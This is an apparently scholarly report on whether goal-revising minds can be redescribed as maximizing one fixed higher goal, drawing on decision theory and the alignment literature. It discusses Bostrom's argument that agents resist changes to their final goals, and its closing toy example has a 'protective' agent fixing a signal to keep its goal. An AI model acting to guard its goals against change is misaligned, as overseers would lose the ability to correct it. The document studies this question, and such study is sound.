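# Redescribing minds that revise their goals as optimizers of one fixed higher goal

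## The claim that every goal-revising mind has one fixed higher goal

Much theoretical writing about artificial intelligence treats a mind as a goal plus a separate, general ability to plan and learn that would serve any other goal just as well. Some critics hold that this picture cannot fit a general intelligence, because human beings, the only known general intelligences, form goals and give them up during their lives. Defenders usually reply that someone who moves from one goal to another was pursuing a more general goal all along, and that the two goals were stages of that pursuit. If this reply works for one person, it works for every mind that revises its goals. The dispute draws on decision theory (the mathematical study of choice), the philosophy of practical reason (the study of what counts as a reason for doing something), and AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that pursue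 what people want them to pursue).

### Final goals, utility functions, histories and policies

Suppose a woman called Ruth lives for chess until she is twenty-four. She studies endgames and goes to bed early before tournaments. Then a friend talks her into going to a piano recital. She starts piano lessons out of curiosity, and two years later she has sold her chess books and practises for four hours a day.

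A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Ruth studied endgames in order to win, so studying them was never a final goal of hers. Playing chess well may have been one. But if she played chess to please her father, then his approval was the final goal, and she may have turned to music as a better way of getting it. Much of the dispute is about whether a change of goals can always be explained by a further goal that stays the same, as his approval does here.

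A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever outcome, or gamble over outcomes, has the higher expected number (the average of the numbers, weighted by probability). At twenty-two, Ruth might give 10 to a year of good chess, 4 to a year of good music and 0 to a year of neither. A coin toss between a chess year and an empty one would then have an expected number of 5, so she would prefer it to a certain year of music. At thirty, she gives 10 to music and 4 to chess, and would choose the certain year of music over the toss. Counted this way, she has had two successive utility functions.

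Ruth's *history* is the complete sequence of what she observes and does, including the endgames, the recital and the sale of the books. Her *policy* specifies what she does after every possible sequence of observations, so it also covers lives she never led, such as the one in which the pianist fell ill and the friend took her to the cinema. Ruth need not know her policy or consult it. Suppose a utility function assigns numbers to whole histories and gives the highest number to a life of chess up to the recital and music after it. This function is the same when Ruth is twenty-two and when she is thirty, because the histories it ranks include her change of heart.

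### The goal-plus-optimizer model

In this report, the *goal-plus-optimizer model* is the picture of a mind as a fixed final goal together with a general ability to achieve whatever goal it has. The model is widely accepted partly because of a definition of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveyed what psychologists and others had meant by the word and reduced it to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

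To turn the sentence into a measurement, Legg and Hutter had to give the agent a goal. If the designer builds the goal in, each agent can have only one. If the tester explains the goal in words, the test excludes anything without language, and even a dog or a cat would understand little. So they added a signal, the *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's present situation is, and made it the agent's goal to get as much reward as possible. They granted that this goal is in a sense fixed, but added that in a broader sense it is flexible, since the environment determines what earns the reward. Similarly, an animal in training may do a different trick each day, depending on what the trainer rewards, and still be described as having the single goal of getting more treats.

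In their formal version the environment and the agent take turns. The environment sends an observation *o* and a reward *r*, the agent answers with an action *a*, and the result is a history *o*₁*r*₁*a*₁*o*₂*r*₂*a*₂ and so on. The agent is a function π from the history so far to the probabilities of its next action, which makes π a policy, with chance allowed. A standard score for its success in an environment μ, which Legg and Hutter consider first, is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

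V = (1/Γ) · E(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the weights shrink, Γ is the sum of the weights, and E is the average over the histories that π and μ can produce together. The weights matter because "as much reward as possible" does not specify a single goal. An agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn has 90 after a hundred turns. One that explores for eighty turns at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn has only 36, but on a plain sum it is ahead by turn 1,000, with 936 to 900. Which agent did better depends on how one weighs near reward against distant reward, and γ expresses that choice as a number without settling it. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence, and whatever the value of γ, some task requires an agent to look further ahead than that value allows. So they dropped the discounting and admitted only environments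 in which the total reward cannot exceed a fixed limit. An agent's score in such an environment is its expected total reward, with every turn counting equally. Its intelligence is the weighted sum of these scores over all such environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from this definition, welcomes the link between intelligence and performance across many environments, and rejects only the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting.

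Legg and Hutter's definition is more modest than the model because it leaves open how the agent works; π could be a program that prints the digits of a number, or a person pressing buttons. They score an agent against a goal without claiming that the agent contains a goal. They even allow that something with no objective might be intelligent in the abstract, though they think nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence.

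In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom equates intelligence roughly with skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on one island. He also argues that an agent has a reason to stop anyone, itself included, from altering its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

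The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the model most explicitly, in order to attack it. *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, a 2022 question on the forum LessWrong, lists what people who write about AI risk seem to assume about an artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this picture, the AGI has a single "terminal", or final, goal. The goal is a fixed part of the system's structure, and nothing that happens inside the system will ever modify it. An outermost loop, the "wrapper", surrounds all the system's abilities, aims at the goal and picks which ability to use at each moment.

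The abilities may be very general (planning, proving theorems, guessing what people think), and each optimizes for some narrower aim. If the system wins at chess, its chess routine explains the win, because a desire for paperclips contains no information about how to play chess. The wrapper controls these abilities, but they don't control the wrapper. So nostalgebraist asks what the wrapper adds, and why anyone should expect it.

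### Two criticisms of the model

In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), the cognitive scientists David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas criticize the definition on the ground that an environment does not really hand out rewards. Some of its states are better than others relative to the agent's goals, so talk of reward presupposes an agent that already attaches values to states. To define a goal is to define a problem, and they argue that an intelligence that works only on problems defined by something else is limited. In their view, general intelligence begins earlier, "in the formation or identification of the problems to be solved". An agent gains a perspective on its surroundings when it acquires a goal, and they expect this to happen gradually. For example, two agents may meet without knowing each other's goals, and their own goals take shape through the meeting. Similarly, a baby learning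 to talk at first says nothing clear and has nothing clear to say. They also think a single "universal" goal would not repair the definition, because actions that served one part of it would damage another.

This argument is about what the word "intelligence" ought to cover. It gives a good reason to think that a score for achieving goals leaves something out. Legg and Hutter's reward does not supply the missing part, because somebody has to decide what earns the reward. The argument does not rule out a very capable agent with a fixed goal.

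nostalgebraist argues from an example. Writers on AI often cite the leap in ability from other apes to humans as the model for what machines may do. Yet human goals change over time, and people often permit the change or welcome it, whereas a wrapper would try to prevent it. Whatever produced the leap, it did not need a wrapper. Human abilities look more like tools that a person can plug into one purpose after another. In a follow-up, nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, describes a child who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses (a topic in physics) at thirty. The eight-year-old had no grasp of what the thirty-year-old would care about, and did not need one. On this view people can revise their values much as they revise their beliefs, and for some of the same reasons.

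Human beings show at most that a mind can have general ability without a wrapper. Rob Bensinger, replying in the same discussion, accepts that goals may be unstable at first but predicts that they will stabilize. He compares a mind with changing goals to a woman who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. She wants to chain up the wolf, the wolf has its own plans, and both would do better to agree on a compromise and permanently rebuild themselves to pursue it. If he is right, the model fits powerful minds only after the early stage that the critics describe. This is a forecast, and one could accept it while granting everything nostalgebraist claims about people.

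### The redescription objection

A more ambitious reply, which makes no concession to the critics, is the *redescription objection*. This is the claim that any goal-revising mind can be described as pursuing a fixed higher goal, so goal revision is no counterexample to the goal-plus-optimizer model. On this view, Ruth and the child with the spaceships both fit the model. People who make this reply may have either of two arguments in mind, one of which is formal.

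1. Everything a goal-revising mind does, its changes of goal included, belongs to its policy.
2. For every policy there is a utility function over histories that the policy maximizes.
3. An agent whose policy maximizes a utility function has that function as its fixed goal.
4. So every goal-revising mind has a fixed goal, which is higher than the goals it revises because it ranks the histories in which they come and go.

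Premise 2 is mathematical, and one can construct the required function for any behaviour. The argument doesn't depend on why Ruth changed, so it would work equally well if she had left chess after a blow to the head.

The rational version concerns only changes that a mind makes for a reason.

1. A mind that changes a final goal for a reason takes something to count in favour of the new goal over the old one.
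2. A consideration can count in favour of a goal, for that mind, only if it bears on something the mind already pursues.
3. So the mind was already pursuing a higher goal, by whose standard the new goal does better than the old.
4. If the mind later changes the higher goal for a reason, the same steps apply to that change. The series cannot go on for ever, so it ends in a goal that the mind has no reason to change.
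5. So every mind that revises its final goals for reasons has a fixed higher goal.

According to the argument, Ruth has a lasting wish for something that chess gave her and music gave her more of, perhaps absorption in a difficult skill. Such a wish would be a fact about her psychology, and she could be wrong about it. The argument does not cover the blow to the head. The formal version depends mostly on premise 3, which moves from a function that fits to a goal that the agent has. The rational version depends mostly on premise 2, a substantial thesis about reasons that some philosophers reject.

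### Where the two versions come from

Advocates seldom write out their premises, and some of the best material for the objection comes from critics. nostalgebraist supports the formal version by adding in a footnote that the model may require only an AI that behaves "just as though" it had the outermost loop. If that behaviour is enough, a utility function that fits all of Ruth's behaviour seems to be enough as well.

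A respondent in that discussion, writing as TekhneMakre, defends a more careful claim related to the formal version. TekhneMakre argues that an agent that has large effects on the world must have taken actions that add up to those effects, and that to that extent its behaviour can be more nearly described as optimizing a utility function. This claim is a matter of degree and would fit an aimless agent poorly, whereas premise 2 is equally true of aimless and determined agents.

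The AI researcher Ben Goertzel admires Weinbaum's work, but he too comes close to the objection. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, he writes that one can often look back over the course of an open-ended intelligence and identify a goal it was implicitly pursuing, but that it is generally impossible or infeasible to predict what goals it will appear to have after its next transformation. A defender of the formal version can accept both points. Goertzel also says that such a mind need not have any top-level motivation, but he suspects that there is more to it. He proposes that its other goals tend to be subgoals of two: to persist as an individual, and to grow into something beyond its present self. Read strictly, these are two fixed higher goals, though Goertzel is sympathetic to a view that was supposed to do without them.

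The rational version comes from arguments for the stability of goals. Roger Dearnaley, another respondent to nostalgebraist, gives the usual example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill people. By the same reasoning, an agent that uses its utility function to decide whether to replace that function will always decide against it. An agent that decides to replace it must then, it seems, have used something else to decide, and a defender of the objection will say that this was its real goal. Dearnaley draws a different lesson. He says that most people are willing to consider a better set of values, and that designers could build machines that treat their own objective as uncertain and learn about it from humans.

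Bostrom describes cases in which an agent would agree to change its final goals. It may adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it. It may discard part of a complicated goal if that part takes more resources to store than it is worth. It may already have the final goal of becoming a compassionate agent. In each case an existing goal gives the agent a reason to make the change. Bostrom suggests a similar explanation for someone who does not much like children but decides to have one, foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Such a person may place a final value on becoming someone who cares in that way, or on a role in life that brings the change with it. But he offers these only as possible explanations of complicated human behavior, and he allows that people often seem content to let their final goals drift, so the universal claim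 in premise 2 goes well beyond what he says.

Quintin Pope, who shares nostalgebraist's doubts about the wrapper, describes moral philosophy as a negotiation. A person whose everyday values give no guidance on which charity to support may take up utilitarianism (the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall), find that it conflicts with their older values in familiar cases, and then limit it or drop it. The person uses the older values to decide whether to accept the new one, as the rational version requires. Once accepted, though, the new value presumably influences later decisions too, and it is hard to say which of the person's values is the fixed one.

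Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has done much to spread the image of the AI with one unalterable goal, comes close to the objection in terms he defines on Arbital, a reference site to which he contributed many entries. His entry *Preference framework* defines the term as a fixed algorithm that determines what an agent prefers, and that may update as it does so. His main example is an agent that has one utility function while a switch is off and another once somebody presses it. His entry *Meta-utility function* applies that term to structures composed of several simple utility functions, and includes agents that learn the "correct" function from evidence about some ideal.

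So in these entries a rule stays fixed while the agents' preferences change, but Yudkowsky declines to call that rule a goal. He chose the wider term to avoid presuming that the whole arrangement amounts to a coherent utility function of the kind that decision theorists derive from axioms about preference.

### What each side stands to gain

If the objection succeeds, critics would lose human beings as a counterexample. Weinbaum and Veitas would lose the stage they place before problem-solving, since forming a problem would be a way of solving an older problem the mind already had. The objection would also weaken the practical hope behind nostalgebraist's question, because nobody could build an agent without a wrapper. nostalgebraist thinks such agents might be open to persuasion and unsure of their own values, as people are, while agents with a wrapper are inevitably hard to align.

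Defenders would gain a model that covers every mind, which would apparently let them apply Bostrom's conclusions to all minds, such as that they will guard their goals and gather resources. But if Ruth has a fixed higher goal, then someone with such a goal can still be talked into a recital that changes her life. A defender who counts Ruth as a case of the model therefore cannot infer from the model alone that an AI will resist having its goals changed. The defender would also need to know something about what the AI's higher goal is.

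If the formal version succeeds, critics can still reply that they were never talking about behaviour. A commenter on *In defense of wrapper minds*, a reply to nostalgebraist, insists that the word "wrapper" was always about how an agent makes its decisions, because observed behaviour is compatible with many different ways of acting in new situations. The rational version, if sound, would answer this objection, since a goal that supplies Ruth's reasons is part of how she decides. But it would not cover people who change through habit, illness or slow drift, and an opponent of the model could base their case on those people.

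Even if both versions of the claim fail, much of the case for worrying about powerful AI could survive. TekhneMakre points out that a mind that keeps changing its goals, with no coherent higher goal, will still pursue most of the things that are useful for almost any purpose.

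## Why any behaviour can be described as maximizing a utility function

The formal version of the redescription objection depends on a utility function that anyone can construct for an agent whose policy they know. For example, in the week when Ruth's friend invites her out, she either hears the recital or, if the pianist falls ill, goes to the cinema. Afterwards she either takes up the piano or carries on with chess. Her policy is to take up the piano after the recital and carry on with chess after the film. The utility function assigns 1 to the two possible histories in which she follows this policy and 0 to the other two, so she maximizes it by following her policy.

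| What Ruth sees | What she does next | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| recital | piano | 1 |
| recital | chess | 0 |
| film | chess | 1 |
| film | piano | 0 |

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the recital goes ahead. Ruth's policy always produces a history worth 1, so its expected utility is 1. A policy of sticking to chess whatever she saw would have an expected utility of 0.1, and a policy of taking up the piano whatever she saw would have 0.9. No history is worth more than 1, so no policy can do better than Ruth's, whatever the probability of the recital. Swapping the 1s and 0s gives a utility function that fits a woman who does the exact opposite of Ruth.

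The recipe is the same for a life of any length:

1. Write down the agent's policy π, assuming for now that it leaves nothing to chance.
2. Collect every complete history in which the agent's action at each turn is the one that π gives.
3. Let U be 1 for the histories in this collection and 0 for all others.
4. Whatever the environment does, an agent that follows π ends up with a history in the collection. Its expected utility is therefore 1, and no policy can do better.

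π is optimal, and any other optimal policy must match it in every situation that has some chance of arising.

An even simpler function, which gives every history the number 5, also fits Ruth. Every policy then has an expected utility of 5, so every policy is optimal, including hers. Unlike the function made of 1s and 0s, this one does not distinguish her from anyone else. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a post that places value only on the final state of the world, identifies the same case, in which all the final states have equal value.

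The best-known statement of the construction is in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who notes that others had given it before him. His version awards 1 for every turn on which the agent does what its policy specifies. This works if the agent always runs for the same number of turns, but can fail otherwise. For example, an agent whose policy is to unplug itself on turn 3 earns 3 by following the policy, but would earn 9 by refusing on turn 3 and then following the policy for seven more turns. Scoring whole histories instead of individual turns avoids the problem.

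### An agent that pays to go round in a circle

Suppose an agent's preferences change every day. On Monday it has item A and pays $1 to swap it for B. On Tuesday it pays $1 to swap B for C, and on Wednesday it pays $1 to swap C for A. It now has the item it started with and $3 less. Ruth would do something similar if she sold her chess books cheaply to buy sheet music, got tired of the piano, and bought the books back at full price.

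No utility function *u* over the items alone fits these swaps. The agent paid for B on Monday, so *u*(B) must be greater than *u*(A). By the same reasoning, *u*(C) is greater than *u*(B) and *u*(A) is greater than *u*(C), so *u*(A) would have to be greater than itself. Counting the money as part of the outcome does not help much, because the three swaps then imply that the agent prefers A and 3 less in money to A with its money intact.

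Now let the function assign numbers to items on particular days. B on Monday, C on Tuesday and A on Wednesday are each worth 2, every other combination of item and day is worth 0, and each unit of money is worth 1. The agent has four possible plans.

| Plan | Value of items held | Paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every swap | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Swap on Monday only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap on Monday and Tuesday | 4 | 2 | 2 |
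| Make all three swaps | 6 | 3 | 3 |

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales considers an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. He describes the agent with a single utility function, the same on all three days, that makes this circle of trades the best plan. A function over whole histories is easier to construct. It gives 1 to the history in which the agent makes the three swaps and 0 to every other.

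### How finely to divide outcomes

The dated function succeeds where the first one failed because it divides the outcomes more finely. Decision theorists usually justify talk of utility functions with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, the agent always maximizes the expected value of some utility function. One axiom is *transitivity*: an agent that prefers C to B and B to A must prefer C to A. An agent's choices can violate this axiom only if the same outcome appears in more than one comparison. When outcomes are items, the agent prefers B to A on Monday, C to B on Tuesday, and A to C on Wednesday, which violates transitivity. When outcomes are dated items, B on Monday and B on Tuesday are different outcomes, so no outcome appears in more than one of these comparisons and the choices don't violate the axiom.

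Dividing the outcomes more finely also adds utilities that one can choose freely. Three items need three utilities, three items on three days need nine, and the 27 possible sequences of items need 27. The agent's three choices impose only three conditions, which are easy to meet with nine or 27 utilities.

Dividing outcomes more finely is often reasonable, though it is hard to know where to stop. In a 2021 post discussed below, Katja Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not tricked the traveller out of two fares, because being home after a week in Paris is a different outcome from never having gone.

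The philosopher John Broome's 1993 essay "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" describes Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. Maurice can answer that staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains are different outcomes, since only the second is cowardly. His preferences are then no longer circular. But anyone with circular preferences can give an answer of this kind. If any difference between two situations can make them different outcomes, no choices ever violate the transitivity axiom.

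Broome concludes that the axioms must be supplemented by a principle about when two outcomes count as the same. He proposes that outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Under this principle, Maurice's two ways of staying at home count as different if cowardice is a reason against doing something. For the agent that wants B on Mondays and C on Tuesdays, having an item on Monday counts as a different outcome from having it on Tuesday only if something about the days makes it rational to care which item one has. Because the principle is a claim about what is worth caring about, Broome thinks the "moderate Humean" of his title, who believes that reason requires only consistent preferences, cannot accept it. It is also awkward for defenders of the formal version, whose argument was attractive because it required no view about reasons.

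In his essay "True Believers", the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Given that belief and that desire, it ought to stay where it is, and it does. Dennett objects that this description doesn't help anyone predict the lectern's behaviour any better than they already could. The lectern has only one policy, so it maximizes every utility function. If two porters carried it to a storeroom, one could say that it had always wanted to be carried there on that day. Such an attribution is empty because it would fit whatever happened.

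Shah gives examples that are closer to AI: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A, and an agent that follows a table of actions filled in at random. Each maximizes the utility function that the construction supplies, and it is hard to see how anyone could exploit them, because they do not seem to have preferences. He adds that any of them could in principle be intelligent. The twitching robot, for example, might contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its twitches. So one cannot infer that a system has a goal just because it is intelligent and some utility function fits its behaviour.

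This matters for the familiar argument that a powerful maximizer will cause a catastrophe if its utility function is even slightly wrong. Suppose the function assigns 1 or 0 to each history, and its designer mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the result is only a sore toe. The argument is much more plausible for functions that are simple enough to express a recognizable goal but misspecify some broad concept in it.

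### Rewards on present states, and policies that use chance

The construction needs whole histories. It fails for some behaviour if the numbers can depend only on the present state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this restriction in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A *Markov reward function* bases reward only on the agent's present state, or on a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. Such functions are standard in reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by rewarding it. The researchers considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

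One of their examples, which has two states with two actions in each, can be pictured as an agent that walks back and forth between two rooms and leaves the window in each room open or shut. The designer wants every policy to be equally good except the one that leaves both windows open, which should be worse. The agent's total reward is the sum of what it earns in each room. If leaving only the first window open is as good as shutting both, then opening the first window loses no reward. The same reasoning applies to the second window. Opening both therefore loses no reward, and the bad policy ties with the three good ones. The designer can avoid this by accepting a weaker result, in which the good policies may differ in value so long as each beats the bad one. A reward of 1 for every shut window achieves this.

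Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward function exists for a given task and environment, and construct one if it does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express three classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where risk matters.

None of this refutes premise 2 of the formal version, which concerns utility functions over histories. A reward that could depend on what the agent did in the other room would easily express the window task. Legg and Hutter allow such rewards, because their environment may base each reward on everything that has happened so far. But the result does show how much the premise depends on using histories. Fixed rewards for playing chess and playing the piano cannot make it best for Ruth to play chess before the recital and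 the piano after it, unless her present state includes whether she has been to the recital. Adding this to her state is another case of dividing outcomes more finely.

Policies that use chance raise a different difficulty. Suppose an agent tosses a coin every morning and drinks tea on heads and coffee on tails. Its expected utility is

½ · *u*(tea) + ½ · *u*(coffee)

and an average cannot be greater than the larger of the two numbers. If tea is worth more than coffee, always drinking tea is better than tossing the coin. If they are worth the same, tossing the coin is optimal, but so is always drinking tea. The result is general, because any randomizing policy amounts to a lottery over policies that leave nothing to chance, and its expected utility is the average of theirs. A randomizing policy can therefore tie for best, but it can never be the only optimum.

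So premise 2 holds for the coin-tosser, but only in a weak sense. If we assign 1 to every history the coin-tosser might produce, the coin-tosser maximizes this function, but so does someone who never drinks coffee. The function permits tossing the coin but doesn't explain why the agent does it. As before, describing the outcomes in more detail secures the result. If the history records how the coin landed, "tea after heads, coffee after tails" becomes an ordinary policy, and the original construction applies to it.

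### Whether competence limits the possible goals

Some writers on AI, including Yudkowsky, expect the pressure to act competently to restrict what an advanced agent can be like. Their arguments usually rely on *dominated* strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) defines one strategy as dominating another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The agent that pays 3 to end up with A seems to follow a dominated strategy, since it could have kept both A and the money. An agent much more capable than we are would presumably avoid such mistakes, or at least any we could notice, so these writers conclude that we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximizer.

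Shah replies that everything looks like an expected utility maximizer, so looking like one does not restrict behaviour. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo found Shah broadly correct but thought the issue more complex than Shah suggested.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks Shah's reply proves less than people take it to prove, for two reasons. First, it covers only what is logically possible, and coherence arguments could make some behaviours much more likely than others even if they rule none out. Second, whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can find a function that fits it.

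Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to a 7-dollar membership with morning classes, and then saves a dollar by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays 6 dollars for a worse membership than the one it had for 5. Someone could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But suppose the program has separate preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for money, and weighs them differently in different comparisons. Then both the program, by its own preferences, and the people who built it have a reason to change how it chooses. Its behaviour will probably change, even though a utility function fitted it all along.

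She also guesses that a creature that will trade one red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to start valuing its exact series of trades for its own sake. Settling on one rate wastes less, so the creature pursues its ends more effectively. If she is right, agents with goals like the ones in the construction are possible but rare. She admits she doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Human beings are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument does not obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences inside it.

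Grace's reply is persuasive about what to expect from advanced AI, but it does not help the formal version. The reply distinguishes the preferences an agent really has, which are structural goals, from those an observer can read into its behaviour, and the formal version relies on that distinction being unnecessary.

Bales assesses the whole argument from exploitation to expected utility, and rejects each of its three premises as it stands.

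The first premise is that an agent that violates any of the axioms will accept a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off. Bales thinks this is unsupported for one axiom, *continuity*. An agent that violates continuity might, for example, pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however tiny the risk. That is odd, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent ends up worse off.

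The second is that an AGI will avoid being exploitable, which Bales also doubts. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's own preferences are consistent. An exploitable preference does harm only if somebody knows about it and can take advantage of it, and such a person could often use fraud or force even against an agent with perfect preferences. Avoiding exploitation also takes effort that could have gone into, say, understanding financial markets better, and exact maximization takes an infeasible amount of computation for an agent that represents the world in fine detail. Bales accepts the weaker claim that development will push AGI some way towards being unexploitable, especially in situations it is likely to meet.

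His third argument is that we would learn nothing useful from knowing that an AGI acts as if it maximized expected utility, unless we also knew something about its utility function and limited what it could believe. A man who drinks seawater might like being ill, or he might believe that seawater cures illness. If we leave both his desires and his beliefs open, any behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility. One might argue that successful agents will tend to have simple utility functions, or study how current techniques shape the goals of current systems, but either approach relies on a substantial claim about AI that does not follow from the axioms.

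The coherence argument and the redescription objection are hard to combine. A defender of the goal-plus-optimizer model might want to say that Ruth's change of heart is no counterexample, because a fixed utility function covers it, and also that capable agents will stop changing their goals, because changing them is wasteful. But if the fixed function covers Ruth's whole life, then by that function she wasted nothing when she sold her chess books. To call the sale wasteful, the defender has to measure it against something narrower, such as her wish to own the books or her preference for more money, which are the changing goals the redescription was meant to replace.

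### What the formal version proves

Premise 2 is true. Every policy maximizes some utility function over histories. If the policy is deterministic, we can choose a function that no other policy maximizes, except policies that differ from it only in situations that never arise.

Premise 3 is that an agent whose policy maximizes a utility function has that function as its fixed goal. If "has" means only that the function fits the agent's behaviour, the premise is true by definition, and Ruth has a fixed higher goal in the same sense that the lectern does. The goal-plus-optimizer model then fits every mind because it rules out no behaviour. It therefore doesn't support Bostrom's argument that agents will guard their goals, since there is a function that gives 1 to every history in which Ruth follows her policy, whether that policy is to resist persuasion or to welcome it.

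If "has" means something stronger, the construction gives no reason to believe the premise, and there is some reason to think it false. In the model, as in nostalgebraist's example of paperclips and chess, a goal contains no information about how to achieve it. But the function made of 1s and 0s contains every move Ruth would make in every position she might reach, so nobody can write it down without already knowing her policy. All her skill at chess is in the supposed goal, which leaves nothing for the optimizer to work out.

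## Rules for changing goals and objectives that govern the change

A defender of the redescription objection can also look for something in Ruth that stayed the same and caused her goals to change, and call that her higher goal. This approach doesn't require constructing a function that fits everything she does. Several quite different things could count as this higher goal.

Ruth's brain may simply work so that hearing moving music makes her want to play it. Her new goals would then follow from her old goals and her experience by a fixed rule, as a bruise follows from a knock. Alternatively, she may always have wanted to do whatever was most worth doing without being sure what that was, and have taken the recital as a sign that it was music. In that case her goal stayed the same and she learned more about what it was. Or she may want above all to keep getting better at something, and have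 seen that music was a better goal by that standard because she would improve faster at the piano than at chess.

The fixed rule is a *goal-update rule*, meaning whatever determines an agent's next goals from its present goals and experience. The wish to keep getting better is a *meta-goal*, a fixed objective that guides how an agent changes its goals or is the standard for judging those changes. The wish to do what is most worth doing is an ordinary final goal whose content Ruth does not fully know. People might call any of these her "higher goal", but she could have a goal-update rule without either wish.

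### Why a fixed rule is not yet a goal

Every mind that changes its goals has a goal-update rule, which one can write as

next goals = f(present goals, experience)

where f may involve chance. Ruth's f covers recitals, and it also covers blows to the head, so a defender who looks for a fixed f will always find one. The program of an AI system may stay the same while the system's goals change. Even if the program rewrites itself, it runs on hardware that obeys fixed physical laws, as Ruth's neurons do.

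But a goal makes some outcomes better than others, and f need not. If Ruth had sat through the recital unmoved and gone home to her endgames, her neurons would still have obeyed the laws of physics. Those laws also govern a woman who does the opposite of everything Ruth does, so if they were Ruth's higher goal, both women would have the same higher goal. A program is more specific, since two AI systems can run different programs. But a program that adopts one project after a red light and another after a green light does not thereby favour either project or either light.

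An agent with a goal will also usually try another route when one is blocked. If Ruth wanted a skill that would absorb her more than chess did, she would probably have looked for one even if the friend had never called. If she merely has the kind of brain in which recitals lead to piano lessons, without the recital she would have stayed with chess and not felt that anything was missing.

A chess program has winning as its objective if it chooses moves by comparing how likely each one is to win. It would still have that objective if a programmer were going to change its code tomorrow, so the fact that code is fixed is no reason to think it contains a goal.

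A fixed rule for changing goals does not fully determine what an agent will do. Yudkowsky describes an agent whose utility function depends on a switch. Someone who knows only that rule cannot predict whether the agent will guard the switch, press it or ignore it.

### Four agents facing the same change

Suppose an agent is working on project A and must choose one tool today. Tomorrow a random signal, equally likely to give A or B, will set the only project the agent pursues from then on. Tool A yields 10 if that project is A and nothing if it is B. Tool B yields 11 on project B and nothing on A. A general tool yields 6 on either. By giving up 1 unit of value, the agent can choose today which project the signal will give.

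Four agents might face this choice:

- The *unsuspecting* agent cares only about project A and does not foresee any change.
- The *protective* agent cares only about project A and knows that the signal is coming.
- The *inquiring* agent cares about whichever project is really worth doing. It treats the signal as reliable evidence of which one that is, and it knows that it would learn nothing from a signal it had fixed.
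- The *opportunistic* agent wants to achieve whatever goal it ends up with.

The table gives the value that each agent expects from each plan.

| Plan | Unsuspecting | Protective | Inquiring | Opportunistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, leave the signal alone | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tool B, leave the signal alone | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| General tool, leave the signal alone | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Tool A, fix the signal at A | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
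| Tool B, fix the signal at B | −1 | −1 | 4.5 | 10 |

The unsuspecting agent takes tool A and expects 10, although the signal will send it to project B half the time. The protective agent fixes the signal at A. The general tool is worth only 3 to it, because it sees no value in success on project B. The inquiring agent takes the general tool. If it fixed the signal at B and took tool B, B would still have only an even chance of being worth doing, so it would expect 5.5 minus the price of 1. The opportunistic agent fixes the signal at B, because B pays more than A.

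All four agents will take up whichever project the signal gives, but each acts differently before the signal arrives. Explaining these differences requires mentioning what each agent cares about and what it expects. The history-based construction gives a utility function for each agent, but it would have done so whatever they chose. Only the protective agent guards its present goal in the way Bostrom expects agents to.

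The redescription objection holds for some of these agents. The inquiring agent and the opportunistic agent each have a fixed higher goal that explains what they do before and after the signal. The unsuspecting agent has no such goal. If the signal gives B, it goes from caring only about A to caring only about B, and nothing it pursued before explains what it pursues now. The same would happen to the protective agent if it lacked the means to fix the signal.

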